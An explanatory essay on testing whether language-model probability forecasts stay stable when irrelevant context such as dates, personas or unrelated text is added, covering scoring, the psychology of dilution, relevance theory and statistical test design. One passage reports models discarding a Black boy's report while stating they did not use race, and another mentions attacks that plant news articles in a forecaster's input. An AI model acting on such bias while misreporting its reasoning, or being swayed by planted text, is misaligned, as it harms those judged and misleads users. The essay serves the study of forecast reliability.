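# Irrelevant Context and the Stability of AI Probability Judgments

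## What does it mean for an AI's probability judgment to be stable?

People now use language models, which are programs that continue text, to estimate the probability of future events, such as a bill passing or a central bank cutting rates. The model's estimate is a *probability judgment*. It is stable if it stays the same when the only change to the input is *irrelevant context*, meaning text that should not affect the probability. Researchers call this property *invariance*. They test for it by altering a detail, such as the date in the instructions, the user's location or an unrelated paragraph above the question, and checking whether the answer changes. A program that answered 50% to every question would pass every such test, so a useful forecaster also needs *responsiveness*, meaning that its estimate changes by the right amount when it receives real evidence.

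Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, ran a test of this kind on economic forecasts. One prompt gives three figures for the United States (a central bank interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%) and asks for the interest rate a year later. It has two versions with the same figures, one dated May 15, 2005 and the other February 15, 2030. Both include an instruction to ignore everything the model knows about the world after May 15, 2002, apart from those figures, so it seems the year should make no difference. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 answers to each version from each of three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They repeated this with the figures of 79 other quarters, and with growth and inflation as the things to forecast.

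Over all the dates, the two sets of forecasts differed by far more than chance would explain for every model and every variable, though they did not differ at every date. For example, when given the real date of November 2008 instead of 2030, all three models forecast lower interest rates, growth and inflation, mainly because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. These forecasts are numerical estimates, not probabilities of an event. A model that has knowledge of 2008 has also, in a sense, learned something from the date, so whether the date is irrelevant depends on what the forecaster may legitimately know.

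### Where the number comes from

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The user's question normally follows a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer or operator of the service writes and the user often cannot see. The system prompt in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) opens with "You are an expert superforecaster" and restricts the answer to between 0.05 and 0.95. Some system prompts also contain information unrelated to the question. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, point out that OpenAI's servers pass the current date to the model GPT-5.1 even when the user leaves the system prompt empty. The model's input therefore changes slightly every day, even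 if the question stays the same.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to write one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks "What probability would you assign to the following occurring?" and requires a number between 0 and 1 with four decimal places. However, written numbers tend to cluster on a few values, which can hide small changes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) addresses this by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible digit. Suppose a model writes "95" after assigning probabilities of 0.7 to 9 and 0.3 to 8 for the first digit, and 0.6 to 5 and 0.4 to 0 for the second. The expected value is 87 for the tens plus 3 for the units, or 90. (This is an approximation, since the second digit's probabilities depend on which first digit was written.) If an irrelevant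 sentence changed those probabilities slightly, the model might still write "95" and appear stable.

A second method uses the token probabilities at the answer position instead of a written number. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.42, "No" has 0.18 and other tokens share the rest, then the probability of yes among the valid answers is 0.42/0.60, or 70%. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the same normalisation over the four options of multiple-choice questions. This is harder to do with longer answers. For forecasting questions, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. That average must partly reflect how predictable the wording is, so it is a less direct measure of the probability assigned to the event. The paper also collects a written rating from 1 to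 10 and rescales it.

The third method is repetition. Because of the random draw, an identical prompt can return different answers, a variation called *sampling noise*. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) notes that this happens even at fixed settings. A researcher can ask twenty times and average the written numbers, or ask for a plain yes or no and take the share of yeses. The two procedures can give different results, because a model that put an event at 70% and always named the more likely outcome would answer yes all twenty times, giving a share of 100%.

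Nobody has settled which of the methods gives the best probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects three earlier comparisons with different results. One favours written confidence, another favours token probabilities for less common questions, and the third favours agreement among repeated samples over written confidence. So evidence that one kind of number is stable doesn't establish that the others are.

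### Calibration, the Brier score and what both can miss

A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match frequencies: of the events it puts at 70%, about 70% happen. To measure this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sort answers into ten equal-width bands of confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. (They apply this to benchmark questions, which have known answers, so it is a check on confidence in answers and not on forecasts.)

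The *Brier score* is calculated for each forecast separately, then averaged over all questions. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If seven of ten such forecasts come true, the average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

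The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds. The algebra is short. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't control the second term. The first term is the penalty for error, and it grows with the square of the error. An irrelevant detail that moves a correct forecast by ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected score, which is easy to overlook when the second term is 0.21.

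Worse, a forecaster can have perfect calibration and a constant Brier score while its answers to single questions swing about. Take twenty invented questions, put to a model under two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant date:

| Number of questions | Did the event happen? | Probability, first date | Probability, second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 20% |
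| 2 | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | No | 80% | 20% |

Under either date, eight of the ten events at 80% happened and two of the ten at 20% did, so calibration is exact and the Brier score is 0.16 both times. Yet eight of the twenty forecasts moved by 60 points. The *signed shifts*, which keep their direction, cancel to zero, while the average *absolute shift*, which ignores direction, is 24 points. The swings also reduce accuracy, which comparing the two scores would not reveal. Averaging the two answers to each question would lower the Brier score to 0.124.

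Real models behave somewhat like this, though less dramatically, at least on benchmark questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose by only 0.3 percentage points, but its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by an average of 2.4 points, after a correction for sampling noise. On the tenth of questions where that chance dropped most, it fell by 10 points. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models they tested without step-by-step reasoning.

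### What people do with details that should not matter

Psychologists documented related failures in people decades ago. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman write that every theorist of rational choice accepts invariance, the rule that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. Their first example is a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through it, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through it, 77 are alive after a year and 22 are alive after five. Other respondents read the same statistics as deaths (10, 32 and 66 for surgery; 0, 23 and 78 for radiation). Radiation was preferred by 18% of those who read the survival figures and 44% of those who read the deaths. Experienced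 physicians and business students with statistical training were no less susceptible to this effect than clinic patients.

Tversky and Kahneman's invariance rule concerns choices. Applied to probabilities, it requires that two equivalent descriptions of an event receive the same probability. They add that people obey the rule when the equivalence is obvious, and would always obey it if they first converted every version of a problem into one standard form, which people do not do spontaneously.

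The cancer study changed only the wording, whereas Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) added facts. As Tetlock and Boettger recount in *Accountability* (1989), people in those experiments made confident predictions about a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They moderated their predictions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned details that other subjects had judged useless, such as how many plants he kept. This is the *dilution effect*, in which undiagnostic details weaken the judgment that diagnostic details support.

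Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment using only details that at least 80% of people in a pretest said had no value for the prediction. Further checks confirmed that the details were also uninformative in combination and did not suggest an average student. Subjects read about Robert, who studies 3 or 31 hours a week, and were told to predict an average grade of about 3.0 if they had nothing useful to go on. When they read only his study hours, their predictions differed from that average by 0.575 grade points. When they also read irrelevant details, such as that Robert is cheerful and plays tennis a few times a month, the difference fell to 0.315. A second scenario, closer to a probability judgment, asked how likely it was that a therapy patient abused children, and irrelevant details again moved answers towards the middle of the scale.

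Subjects who expected to justify their answers in an interview diluted more, from 0.62 to 0.11 in Robert's case. Their written thoughts suggest that they put the extra effort into finding meaning in irrelevant facts. One subject, for example, took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades.

Researchers dispute how much of the dilution effect is error. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes it as a sign of averaging, in which people blend a strong clue with a worthless one when they should have left the strong clue's weight unchanged. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue from two experiments that the extra details made the student a worse fit for the category of lazy or diligent students, and that details which fit the category better can reverse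 the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the ordinary assumption that people mention things for a reason. This last objection also applies to prompts, because people often include details in a question on purpose.

The effect is also less dependable than the early studies suggest. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which people who revised their beliefs one piece of evidence at a time largely ignored the neutral pieces. In its own experiments, though, people often reset their probabilities to exactly 0.5 in response to clues with no evidential value, discarding what they had learned before. They did this much more often when the clues were part of a story.

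### Who relies on these numbers

Judgmental forecasting, in which a person or system weighs the evidence and estimates a probability, is most useful where data are too thin for a statistical model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a marked rise in work that uses language models for this task. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, describes a system that takes a yes-or-no question, gathers evidence and returns a single probability. Because the data are thin, users have little to check that probability against. Giving a model more text does not reliably help either. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse, and that rumours were one cause of the worse forecasts.

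Economists have begun to use language models for macroeconomic forecasts, and they often judge a model by its record on past dates. That record is a guide to the model's accuracy next year only if the model would still respond to the same figures in the same way. Eliseev and Seleznev's tests of three models give reason to doubt that it would.

Good average calibration offers little reassurance to someone making a single decision. Suppose a firm can pay $30,000 to insure fully against a loss of $100,000. If it cares only about expected cost, it should buy the insurance when the probability of the loss is above 30%. It would therefore buy at a forecast of 35% but not at 25%. If the gap between those forecasts comes from a date in the system prompt, text the firm may never have seen determines whether it buys. Trading on the probabilities is even riskier. Suppose a trader treats a model's probabilities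 as fair prices and gets 62% for an event in one conversation and 54% in another. The trader will pay 62 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and sell the same contract for 54 cents. Whoever takes the other side of both trades gains 8 cents whether or not the event occurs.

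## When is a piece of context irrelevant to a probability?

A firm whose forecast of a loss rises from 25% to 35% has no complaint if the text behind the rise was evidence, such as an inspector's report of faulty wiring. It does have a complaint if the text was a date with no bearing on the loss. Probability theory has a definition that separates the two cases. Let $A$ be the event, $E$ everything the forecaster already knows, and $Z$ the extra detail. Then $Z$ is irrelevant to $A$ given $E$ when

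$$P(A \mid E, Z) = P(A \mid E),$$

that is, when adding the detail leaves the probability where it was. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows when this happens:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E, Z)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E, Z)} = \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} \times \frac{P(Z \mid A, E)}{P(Z \mid \text{not } A, E)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability of seeing the detail if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose an event has a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A detail that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so the forecast should stay at 30%. If the detail is one and a half times as likely when the event will happen, the odds become 4.5 to 7 and the forecast should rise to about 39%.

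Few details have a ratio of exactly 1, but a ratio of 1.05 would move the forecast only from 30% to 31%. In practice, a tester can treat a detail as irrelevant if its proper effect on the forecast is smaller than a stated tolerance.

Keynes (1921) gives almost the same definition in *A Treatise on Probability* and concludes from it that irrelevance is mutual. If a user's home city is irrelevant to whether the US central bank cuts interest rates, then news of a cut doesn't help anyone guess the city. When it is hard to tell whether a detail bears on an event, it is sometimes easier to ask whether knowing the outcome would help someone guess the detail.

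### Irrelevance depends on what else is known

Whether a fact is relevant to an event's probability can depend on what the observer already knows. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. The probability that they match is 50%, and learning that the first coin landed heads doesn't change it, because the second is still equally likely to land heads or tails. But for someone who has already seen the second coin land heads, the same fact raises the probability from 50% to 100%, and learning that the first coin landed tails would lower it to 0%.

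Dates and places can combine in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether tomorrow's daylight will last longer than the night where they live. Knowing only that it is January leaves the probability at 50% if the user is equally likely to be in either hemisphere. Knowing only that the user is in the southern hemisphere also leaves it at 50% if any time of year is equally likely. Together, the two facts make the answer yes. A tester who adds several details to one prompt therefore has to judge whether they are irrelevant in combination, as Tetlock and Boettger did with their facts about students.

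Keynes gives a similar example. When someone draws balls from an urn by hand, the difference between black and white is usually no reason to expect one ball rather than another. But if the person draws with a magnet, and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, colour matters a great deal.

Two facts that each raise a probability can lower it when combined. Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, retells an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who developed a systematic theory of positive, negative and zero relevance in 1950. Ten chess players, five men and five women, have equal chances of winning a tournament. Three of the five local players are men, so learning that a local player won raises the probability of a male winner from 1/2 to 3/5. Three of the five juniors are also men, so learning that a junior won has the same effect. But only three players are both local and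 junior, and two of them are women, so learning both facts lowers the probability to 1/3.

Keynes also added a stricter definition of irrelevance to deal with evidence that cancels out. Suppose a prompt about an election adds that the candidate won a debate (a likelihood ratio of 1.5) and lost an endorsement (a ratio of 2/3). If the two facts are independent given the result, their ratios multiply to 1 and the forecast should not change. Keynes would call this addition irrelevant "as a whole", but not in the strict sense, because either fact alone would change the probability. The addition is a poor choice of filler for an invariance test, because a model that gave too much weight to the debate would change its forecast, and the tester could mistake this error in weighing evidence for distraction.

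Bowles (1990), in *Propositional Relevance*, objects to making relevance depend on background knowledge. Suppose two facts each prove a conclusion. By Keynes's definition, both are relevant if a person learns them together. But if the person learns one a year earlier, it becomes part of the background, and the other is irrelevant only because it was learned later. Bowles would instead call a statement relevant if, taken alone, it gives the conclusion a probability other than 1/2. That may suit the assessment of arguments, which is his subject, but a forecaster needs the background to judge how far a new detail should move a probability that already rests on other evidence. The order in which the two facts are learned affects which one counts as relevant under Keynes's definition, but it doesn't change the final probability.

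### Dates, places, personas and earlier text

It follows that nobody can draw up a list of irrelevant details that holds for all questions. The details that testers most often vary can each be idle for one question and informative for another:

| Detail in the prompt | A question it has no bearing on | A question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Today is 3 June | Will a fair coin tossed on 10 June land heads? | Will parliament pass the bill by 30 June? |
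| The user is in Osaka | Will the US central bank cut rates at its next meeting? | Will the user need an umbrella tomorrow? |
| The model is to speak as a retired sea captain | Will the US central bank cut rates at its next meeting? | What chance would an old captain give of a rough crossing? |
| Earlier messages discuss a bread recipe | Will the governor win re-election? | Will the user's loaf rise? |

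The date is the hardest of these to classify, because it also indicates how out of date a model's training data are. Training data that end in January 2026 may show who ran a certain company then. If one chief executive in ten leaves each year, the probability that the same person is still in charge is 90% in January 2027 and 73% in January 2029, so a model should not give the same answer on both dates. To make the date irrelevant, a tester has to fix the evidence so that a later date adds no information. In the fake date tests, the testers assume that an instruction to ignore later knowledge does this.

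### When mentioning a detail is itself evidence

The dilution effect may arise partly because people assume that others mention things for a reason. This assumption fits the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that conversation is usually cooperative and has its own maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives one of these maxims as "Be relevant". It is hard to call listeners irrational for expecting speakers to follow it.

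Experimental evidence from people supports this. *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* tested 44 German students on problems that combined a personal description of no diagnostic value with a base rate, meaning how common each type of person was in the group. The students relied more on the description, and less on the base rate, when they read it as a psychologist's written statement than when they read it as a random sample drawn by a computer. A psychologist presumably has reasons for including particular details, unlike a computer sampling at random.

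The definition of irrelevance can handle this if it treats the content of a detail and the act of mentioning it as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a user asks whether a colleague will miss a deadline and adds that the colleague has just bought a boat. If boat owners miss deadlines as often as other people, the content has a ratio of 1. But users may be more likely to mention a boat when they suspect the colleague is distracted. If they mention one in 3% of the cases where the colleague misses the deadline and in 2% of the others, the mention has a ratio of 1.5, and a forecast of 30% should rise to 39%.

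This is a problem for a common experimental method, in which the tester picks a detail such as the user's city at random. The tester knows that the city can't be evidence, but nothing in the model's input shows this, and the user could have mentioned the city because it seemed relevant. Testers can avoid the problem by using text that software inserts automatically, such as a date in the system prompt, or by stating in the prompt that a program chose the sentence at random. If the forecast still changes, Grice's argument no longer justifies the change.

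### Playing a part

A persona can change the question a model is answering. Suppose a developer instructs a model to be a gloomy economist, and its probability of a recession rises from 30% to 55%. If the model is still giving its own estimate, this is a failure of invariance, because the persona carries no evidence about the economy. But the model may be following the instruction correctly by giving the number a gloomy economist would give, in which case the two probabilities are not conflicting estimates of the same thing.

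To remove this ambiguity, the prompt can say that the role applies only to tone and that the number must be the model's best estimate. If the role still changes the number, the change is much harder to defend. A tester can also ask for both the character's estimate and the model's best estimate, and check only whether the second stays the same across roles.

Another approach is to test how a model responds to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models the probability that a coin would land heads in one of two forms. Either a source with a stated record of accuracy reported the probability, or the prompt told the model to assume it, in the strongest version "regardless of any observations". An ideal reasoner would treat the report as testimony and abandon it if enough tosses contradicted it, but would treat the strongest instruction as a constraint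 and never change its answer. So if a model keeps the same number despite contrary evidence, that suggests it is following an instruction rather than estimating the probability.

However, whether a number behaves like an order can depend on how the tester asks for the estimate. Li and colleagues also asked for it with different questions that have the same correct answer, such as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and the probability that the next toss is heads. Under one question, no new evidence moved the estimate away from a reported probability, but under another, that probability carried only as much weight as 54 tosses.

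### Rewrites, additions and changes to the evidence

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) distinguishes three ways to change a prompt. An *information-preserving rewrite* presents the same evidence in other words or another order. An *irrelevant addition* adds text that has no bearing on the question. A *relevant change* removes or replaces evidence. The forecast should change in response to relevant changes, but not to rewrites or irrelevant additions.

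Rewording evidence can remove relevant information. "60 of 200 flights arrived late" can become "140 of 200 flights arrived on time" without losing information, if every flight arrived either late or on time. Changing it to "30% of flights arrived late" loses the number of flights, and with it what Keynes called the *weight* of the evidence, which grows with the amount of relevant evidence even when the probability stays the same. Suppose that, before any tosses, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty then both imply a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If that toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the following one should rise to 60% in the first case and to about 51% in the second.

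Li and colleagues found that models often weigh the same evidence differently when its form changes. They gave nine open-weight models the same coin tosses either as a full sequence or as a count of heads and tails, which should be equivalent, and then showed them further tosses. A perfect reasoner would give 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones. Depending on the model, the old tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when given as a sequence, and 9 to 151 when given as a count. The largest models did no better than the smallest. But when a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 new ones in either form. The experiment tested probability judgments directly, though about coins rather than real events. It means that two versions of a prompt can produce the same probability at first but different ones after new evidence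 arrives, which a test that stops at the first answer would miss.

Dixon also proves a theorem about how much a change of wording can change a probability. Models assign probabilities to phrases, and several phrases can mean the same thing. In his medical example, one wording of a prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while another yields 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the probability of an urgent case is 0.60 both times. Dixon compares two such distributions by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to urgent, 0.15 to routine and 0.05 to unsure. If a paraphrase produces 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05, the distance is 0.01. If a negation produces 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, it is 0.65.

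Let $d$ be the distance between the two distributions over phrases, and suppose that under both wordings the phrases that count as valid answers have a total probability of at least $m$. After the phrases are grouped by meaning and rescaled to add up to 1, the theorem states that the distance between the results is at most

$$\frac{2d}{m},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. The reasoning has two steps. Grouping can't increase the distance, because any set of meanings is also a set of phrases. Rescaling can, because it divides by the total for valid answers, and a small divisor magnifies small differences. (The 2 is there because the divisor may change as well.) For example, if "Yes" has 0.12, "No" has 0.08 and invalid answers have the remaining 0.80, the rescaled probability of yes is 60%. If a new wording moves just 0.01 from "No" to "Yes", it becomes 65%. The theorem allows up to 10 points here,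 but only 2 if all the answers are valid. So a tester who reads forecasts from token probabilities should report how much probability the valid answers had.

The theorem takes $d$ as given, so it cannot predict whether a paraphrase will disturb a particular model. Dixon tested this on two older, small OpenAI models, using invented cases with a known correct probability for each of three states. Over 24 cases, paraphrases kept the estimate within a preset margin 93.8% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the states, which changes no information, lowered those figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. In a further 12 cases per model, an irrelevant administrative sentence moved the answer distribution by average distances of 0.047 and 0.072. Contradictory evidence, chosen to change the answer as much as possible, moved it by 0.174 and 0.258, nearly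 always in the correct direction. The irrelevant sentence therefore had over a quarter of the effect of the contradictory evidence, although its figures are imprecise because there were so few cases.

### Why invariance is not enough

Dixon remarks that "constancy alone is uninformative". A program that answers 50% to every question ignores relevant context, such as opinion polls and court rulings, along with irrelevant context, such as dates and recipes. A program that always gives the historical average for the type of event also ignores both, but this is less obvious, and its answers can even be well calibrated.

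Real models can similarly make a report irrelevant by treating its source as uninformative. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models from OpenAI and Anthropic judge whether a coloured chip came from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. A reporter, who told the truth 80% of the time, announced the colour of another chip from the same urn. The models did not know that figure and had to estimate it. If each urn is 70% its main colour, the probability of a red report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for the red urn and 0.38 for the blue one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.63, which would raise the probability of the red urn from 30% to 41%. If a model puts the reporter's reliability at 50%, the ratio is 1 and the report is irrelevant to its judgment.

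Models discarded the report in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the reporter. They discarded it in 77% when the reporter was described as a Black elementary-school boy, against 17% when the boy was white, often with a statement that they were not using race or age. The description should not have affected the value of the report, but the models discarded both. An instruction to treat such descriptions as irrelevant made the problem worse, because the models then discarded the reports of most sources, including those with no description. Someone who checked only whether different reporters were treated equally could easily mistake that for an improvement.

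The opposite failure is to respond to all context, relevant or not. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) examined models that judge whether text is safe and found that they changed their verdicts about as readily after irrelevant context as after relevant context. This is evidence about classification, not forecasts. Without a test of irrelevant context, a high rate of changed verdicts after relevant context would look like responsiveness.

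### A specification for a test

A tester can guard against both failures by writing down five things before running anything. Here they are for an invented question about a flight from Lisbon to Rome:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the probability that this flight arrives more than 30 minutes late? |
| Evidence held fixed | Of the last 200 flights on the route, 60 arrived more than 30 minutes late. The prompt gives no other information about the flight. |
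| Permitted changes | State the figure as 140 of 200 that did not. Place a bread recipe earlier in the conversation. Give the user's home as Leeds or Osaka. Add that the airline repainted this aircraft last year, as it did the aircraft on 18 of the 60 late flights and 42 of the other 140. |
| Tolerance | The average forecast moves by no more than 2 percentage points, after allowing for sampling noise. |
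| Matched relevant change | Use the same sentence about repainting, with 27 of the 60 late flights in place of 18. The average forecast must rise by between 5 and 13 points. |

The two sentences about repainting differ in one number. In the permitted version, 30% of the late flights and 30% of the others had repainted aircraft, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%. In the relevant version, the shares are 45% and 30%, so the ratio is 1.5 and the correct forecast is 27/69, or about 39%. The sentences have the same length, position and subject, so a difference between the two results can't be explained by the mere presence of extra text or by a suspicion that the user had some reason to mention paint. A program that always answers 30% fails only the last check, while a model that answers 39% after either sentence passes that check but fails the tolerance.

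The entries have to stay fixed once the results are in. Dixon compares changing them afterwards to altering a laboratory scale after seeing the reading one wanted. Most real forecasting questions lack the exact frequencies in this example, so no calculation can show how far the relevant change should move the forecast. The tester can then require only that the forecast move in a given direction by at least a given amount, and has to rely on human judgment to set both. Keynes thought some direct judgment of relevance was unavoidable in any case.

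## How can a context effect be told apart from random variation?

The flight test lets the average forecast move by up to 2 points beyond an allowance for sampling noise, and this allowance can be large. Suppose a model puts the chance of a late arrival at 30%, but at 36% when a bread recipe precedes the question. If its answers to an unchanged prompt typically vary by 6 points, the recipe may have had no effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore argues that testers should compare whole distributions of answers, which requires repeated sampling.

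### The paired experiment

A paired experiment has five steps:

1. Fix the question and the evidence, and write them into a baseline prompt.
2. Write several irrelevant contexts of each kind, such as ten dates and ten recipes, and add each one to a copy of the baseline prompt.
3. Put every prompt to the model many times, in separate conversations and in random order, so that any change in the service during the test affects all the prompts alike.
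4. For each question, compare the answers given with and without the context.
5. Repeat this for many questions and summarise the differences.

The pairing is in the fourth step, where each question serves as its own control. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, and notes that pairing can greatly reduce data noise. Suppose forecasts differ from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. If a tester gave 100 questions with the context and another 100 without it, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of over 4 points. With the same 100 questions in both conditions it might be 0.6 points. (This assumes ten answers per prompt that scatter by 6 points,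 and true effects that vary by 5 points between questions.)

A test needs several contexts of each kind because any single context may have an effect of its own. Eliseev and Seleznev give the deliberately artificial example of a model that answers differently for years that often appear in science fiction. A test that used only 2030 could not distinguish this from a general effect of future dates.

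Sometimes the added text needs its own control. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) measures the effect of attacks that add news articles to a forecaster's input. Any relevant article might move a forecast, so the experiment includes a placebo of five balanced articles per question and counts only the effect beyond the placebo's.

*Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a second control, though it tests medical triage answers rather than forecasts. Some changes to the patient's description had effects larger than sampling noise but indistinguishable from those of ordinary rewording. Such an effect is still a failure of invariance, but it gives no reason to attribute the failure to the particular detail that the tester changed.

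### How large a shift chance alone produces

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the model's answers to one prompt. The average of $n$ baseline answers has variance $s^2/n$, and the average of $m$ answers with the context has variance $s^2/m$. If the context has no effect, the difference $D$ between the two averages has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = s\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$. When $D$ is roughly normal, its average absolute size is

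$$E|D| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

This is the *noise floor*. With $s$ = 6 points, it is 6.8 points when each prompt is answered once and 2.1 points when ten answers to each prompt are averaged. The 6-point move from 30% to 36% is therefore smaller than the average gap between two single answers to the same prompt.

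Only more answers per question will lower the floor on the average absolute shift, and halving it takes four times as many. Adding questions does not lower it, because absolute values cannot cancel out. Adding questions does help in estimating the average signed shift, since chance errors with opposite signs cancel. A tester who cares only about that average, and can collect 1,000 answers per condition, gets a more precise estimate from one answer to each of 1,000 questions than from ten answers to each of 100.

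Real forecasts vary by a similar amount when the input is unchanged. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five runs of a forecasting system on 50 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The standard deviation across runs averaged 4.1 points per question with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini, so two runs would differ by about 4.5 points on average. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, two runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, differed by an average of 6 points, even though each forecast was the median of five answers.

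The normal approximation can also fail badly. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models repeatedly estimated whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The median standard deviation was about 2 points for every model tested, but over six runs, 43% of DeepSeek's forecasts never changed and 21% jumped between 0 and 100. A hypothetical model might never change its answer on four fifths of questions and pick 0 or 100 at random on the rest. Its median standard deviation would be zero, which would put the floor at zero, even though two runs would differ by 10 points on average. Resampling the model's actual answers, question by question, is a safer way to estimate the floor.

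### Signed shifts, absolute shifts and the worst tail

Once each question has a shift, the tester needs a summary, and the choice matters a good deal. Here are four invented patterns over 100 questions, with noise left out:

| What the context does | Mean signed shift | Mean absolute shift | Mean size of the largest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts rise by 2 points | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half rise by 2 points, half fall by 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
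| Ten rise by 20 points, the rest stay put | +2 | 2 | 20 |
| Five rise by 20 points, five fall by 20, the rest stay put | 0 | 2 | 20 |

Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the mean signed shift. The mean absolute shift avoids this, but it can be the same whether context changes every answer slightly or a few answers a lot. A measure of only the largest shifts would show those large changes but leave out most questions.

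Zhang and colleagues define the last two measures for benchmark answers. Let $c_{ij}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly with context $j$, and $c_{i0}$ the same probability without any context. With $M$ contexts and $N$ questions, the change for question $i$ and the *Instability* (INS) are

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij} - c_{i0}, \qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

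*Worst-tail Degradation* (WTD) is the average loss on the questions that suffer most. After sorting the changes from the most negative upwards, so that $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the largest fall, and taking the first $k$ of them (a tenth of all questions in the main experiments),

$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

Both measures have a noise floor, which Zhang and colleagues estimate with a *bootstrap*, a method that draws new samples from the data already collected. They had 20 answers to each question without context, and two answers with each of ten contexts. From the answers without context, they drew one group at random to stand in for the baseline and ten more to stand in for the contexts. Any INS or WTD in this imitation experiment must be due to chance. They subtracted the average of 1,000 such imitations from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, noise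 accounted for 2.2 points of a raw INS of 4.6, and for 10.6 points of a raw WTD of 20.6. The floor is higher for WTD because sorting selects the questions on which the model happened to do worse.

Subtracting the floor overcorrects when the context has a real effect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate is biased. If the true shift is 5 points and each prompt gets ten answers with a standard deviation of 6, the observed absolute shift will average about 5.1 points, because noise lowers it almost as often as it raises it. Subtracting the floor of 2.1 leaves about 2.9 points.

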